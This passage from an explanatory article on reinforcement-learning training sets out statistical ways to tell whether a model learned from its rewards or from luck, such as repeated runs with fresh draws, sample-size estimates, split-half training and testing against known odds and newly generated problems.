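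A high ratio shows that different batches give similar gradients, but those gradients may all point in the wrong direction. If the recorded rewards favor an exaggerated offer, the gradient from every large batch will favor it too. The algorithm can also bias the gradient. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) reports that when language models are trained using GRPO with standard-deviation normalization, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients stays below 1 however large the batch.

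### Repeating the training with new luck

The most direct test for luck is to train again with new draws of the same chance events. The seller can make the same number of offers to new buyers of the same kind, train a second model from the same starting point, and compare the two models. If they tend to make different offers, at least one of them learned luck.

Changing only the model's random seed is a weaker test. The seed affects the order of the data and the replies the model samples, but if the results come from fixed records, every run learns from the same chance outcomes. Suppose the seller has records for 40 buyers per offer. There is about an 18% chance that the unsound offer did better in those records. If it did, runs with different seeds may all prefer it. If each run used new buyers, about 18% of the runs would prefer the unsound offer, and the seller would see from the disagreement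 that the results were unreliable.

The number of runs needed depends on how often luck reverses the decision. If this happens in a share $f$ of draws, the probability that none of $n$ runs shows a reversal is $(1-f)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one reversal, the trainer needs 14 runs if $f$ is 20%, 29 if it is 10%, and 59 if it is 5%. If $n$ runs all agree, $f$ could still be as high as about $3/n$.

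The earlier sample-size formula also works for comparing the average scores of two training methods, if each run counts as one result. If the standard deviation between runs is 30 points, as in the random-reward runs above, detecting a 10-point difference with a 5% chance of error takes about 49 runs of each method. If the standard deviation is 3 points, six runs of each are enough to detect a 3-point difference.

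Using the same draws for both methods within each pair of runs, and new draws for each pair, can reduce these numbers. Mao and colleagues compared two versions of a model this way, training both on the same replies and random rewards in each of 16 pairs.

Few trainers can repeat a full run dozens of times, but even two runs provide some evidence if they cover many decisions. The trainer can measure how much each run changed the model's forecast on every test question. If these changes correlate at 0.25 between the runs, only about a quarter of the variation in what each model learned is common to both.

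An election can't be rerun with different luck, so someone training a forecasting model can randomly split the training events into two halves, keeping related events together, and train a model on each. The difference between the two models overstates the effect of luck on the full run, because each model sees only half the data. The trainer can also simulate sets of outcomes from market prices, so that an event priced at 60 cents happens in 60% of them, and train a model on each set. The prices only need to be roughly right to show how much the trained models vary.

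Agreement between runs is not enough to show good judgment. Models that learned nothing will agree too, so the trainer must also check that training changed their decisions. Models can also share a bias, such as the overconfidence that standard GRPO causes. And if all the draws come from one period, the test can't show whether what the models learned still holds in a later period.

### Testing with known odds

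A tester who knows the true odds can keep luck out of the score by grading a decision on its expected return, or a forecast on its distance from the true probability. In a simulation, the tester knows the odds because they set each buyer's chance of accepting an offer. In a card game, they can calculate the odds from the deck.

Suppose training moves a model's forecast from 70% to 65% for an event whose true probability is 60%. This lowers its expected Brier score by 0.0075. A tester who scores forecasts against actual results would need about 115 such events to detect the improvement with a 5% chance of error. If the tester knows the true probability, comparing one forecast from before training with one from after is enough, apart from random variation in the model's answers. Levy's coin-flip experiment used known probabilities in this way.

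Newly generated problems also prevent a model from answering from memory. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the Qwen model was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues therefore generated new arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Correct rewards gave steady gains on these problems, but random and incorrect rewards did not. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on a 2025 competition written after the model's training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

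A model that improves on new problems may still not have learned from its rewards, since OLMo 2 improved on new arithmetic problems when trained with random rewards. The trainer should therefore give the same test to a control model trained with random rewards. Arithmetic problems also have definite answers, so they can't show whether a model judges uncertain events well. Testing that requires questions about events with a wide range of probabilities, which the model has to work out from the prompt.

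A model that passes a simulated test may still fail on real decisions. In a simulation, the tester decides which facts matter and usually puts them in the prompt, but a forecaster of mergers or elections has to find the relevant facts and decide how much weight to give them. Testing this ability requires enough real events from a later period to average out the luck.
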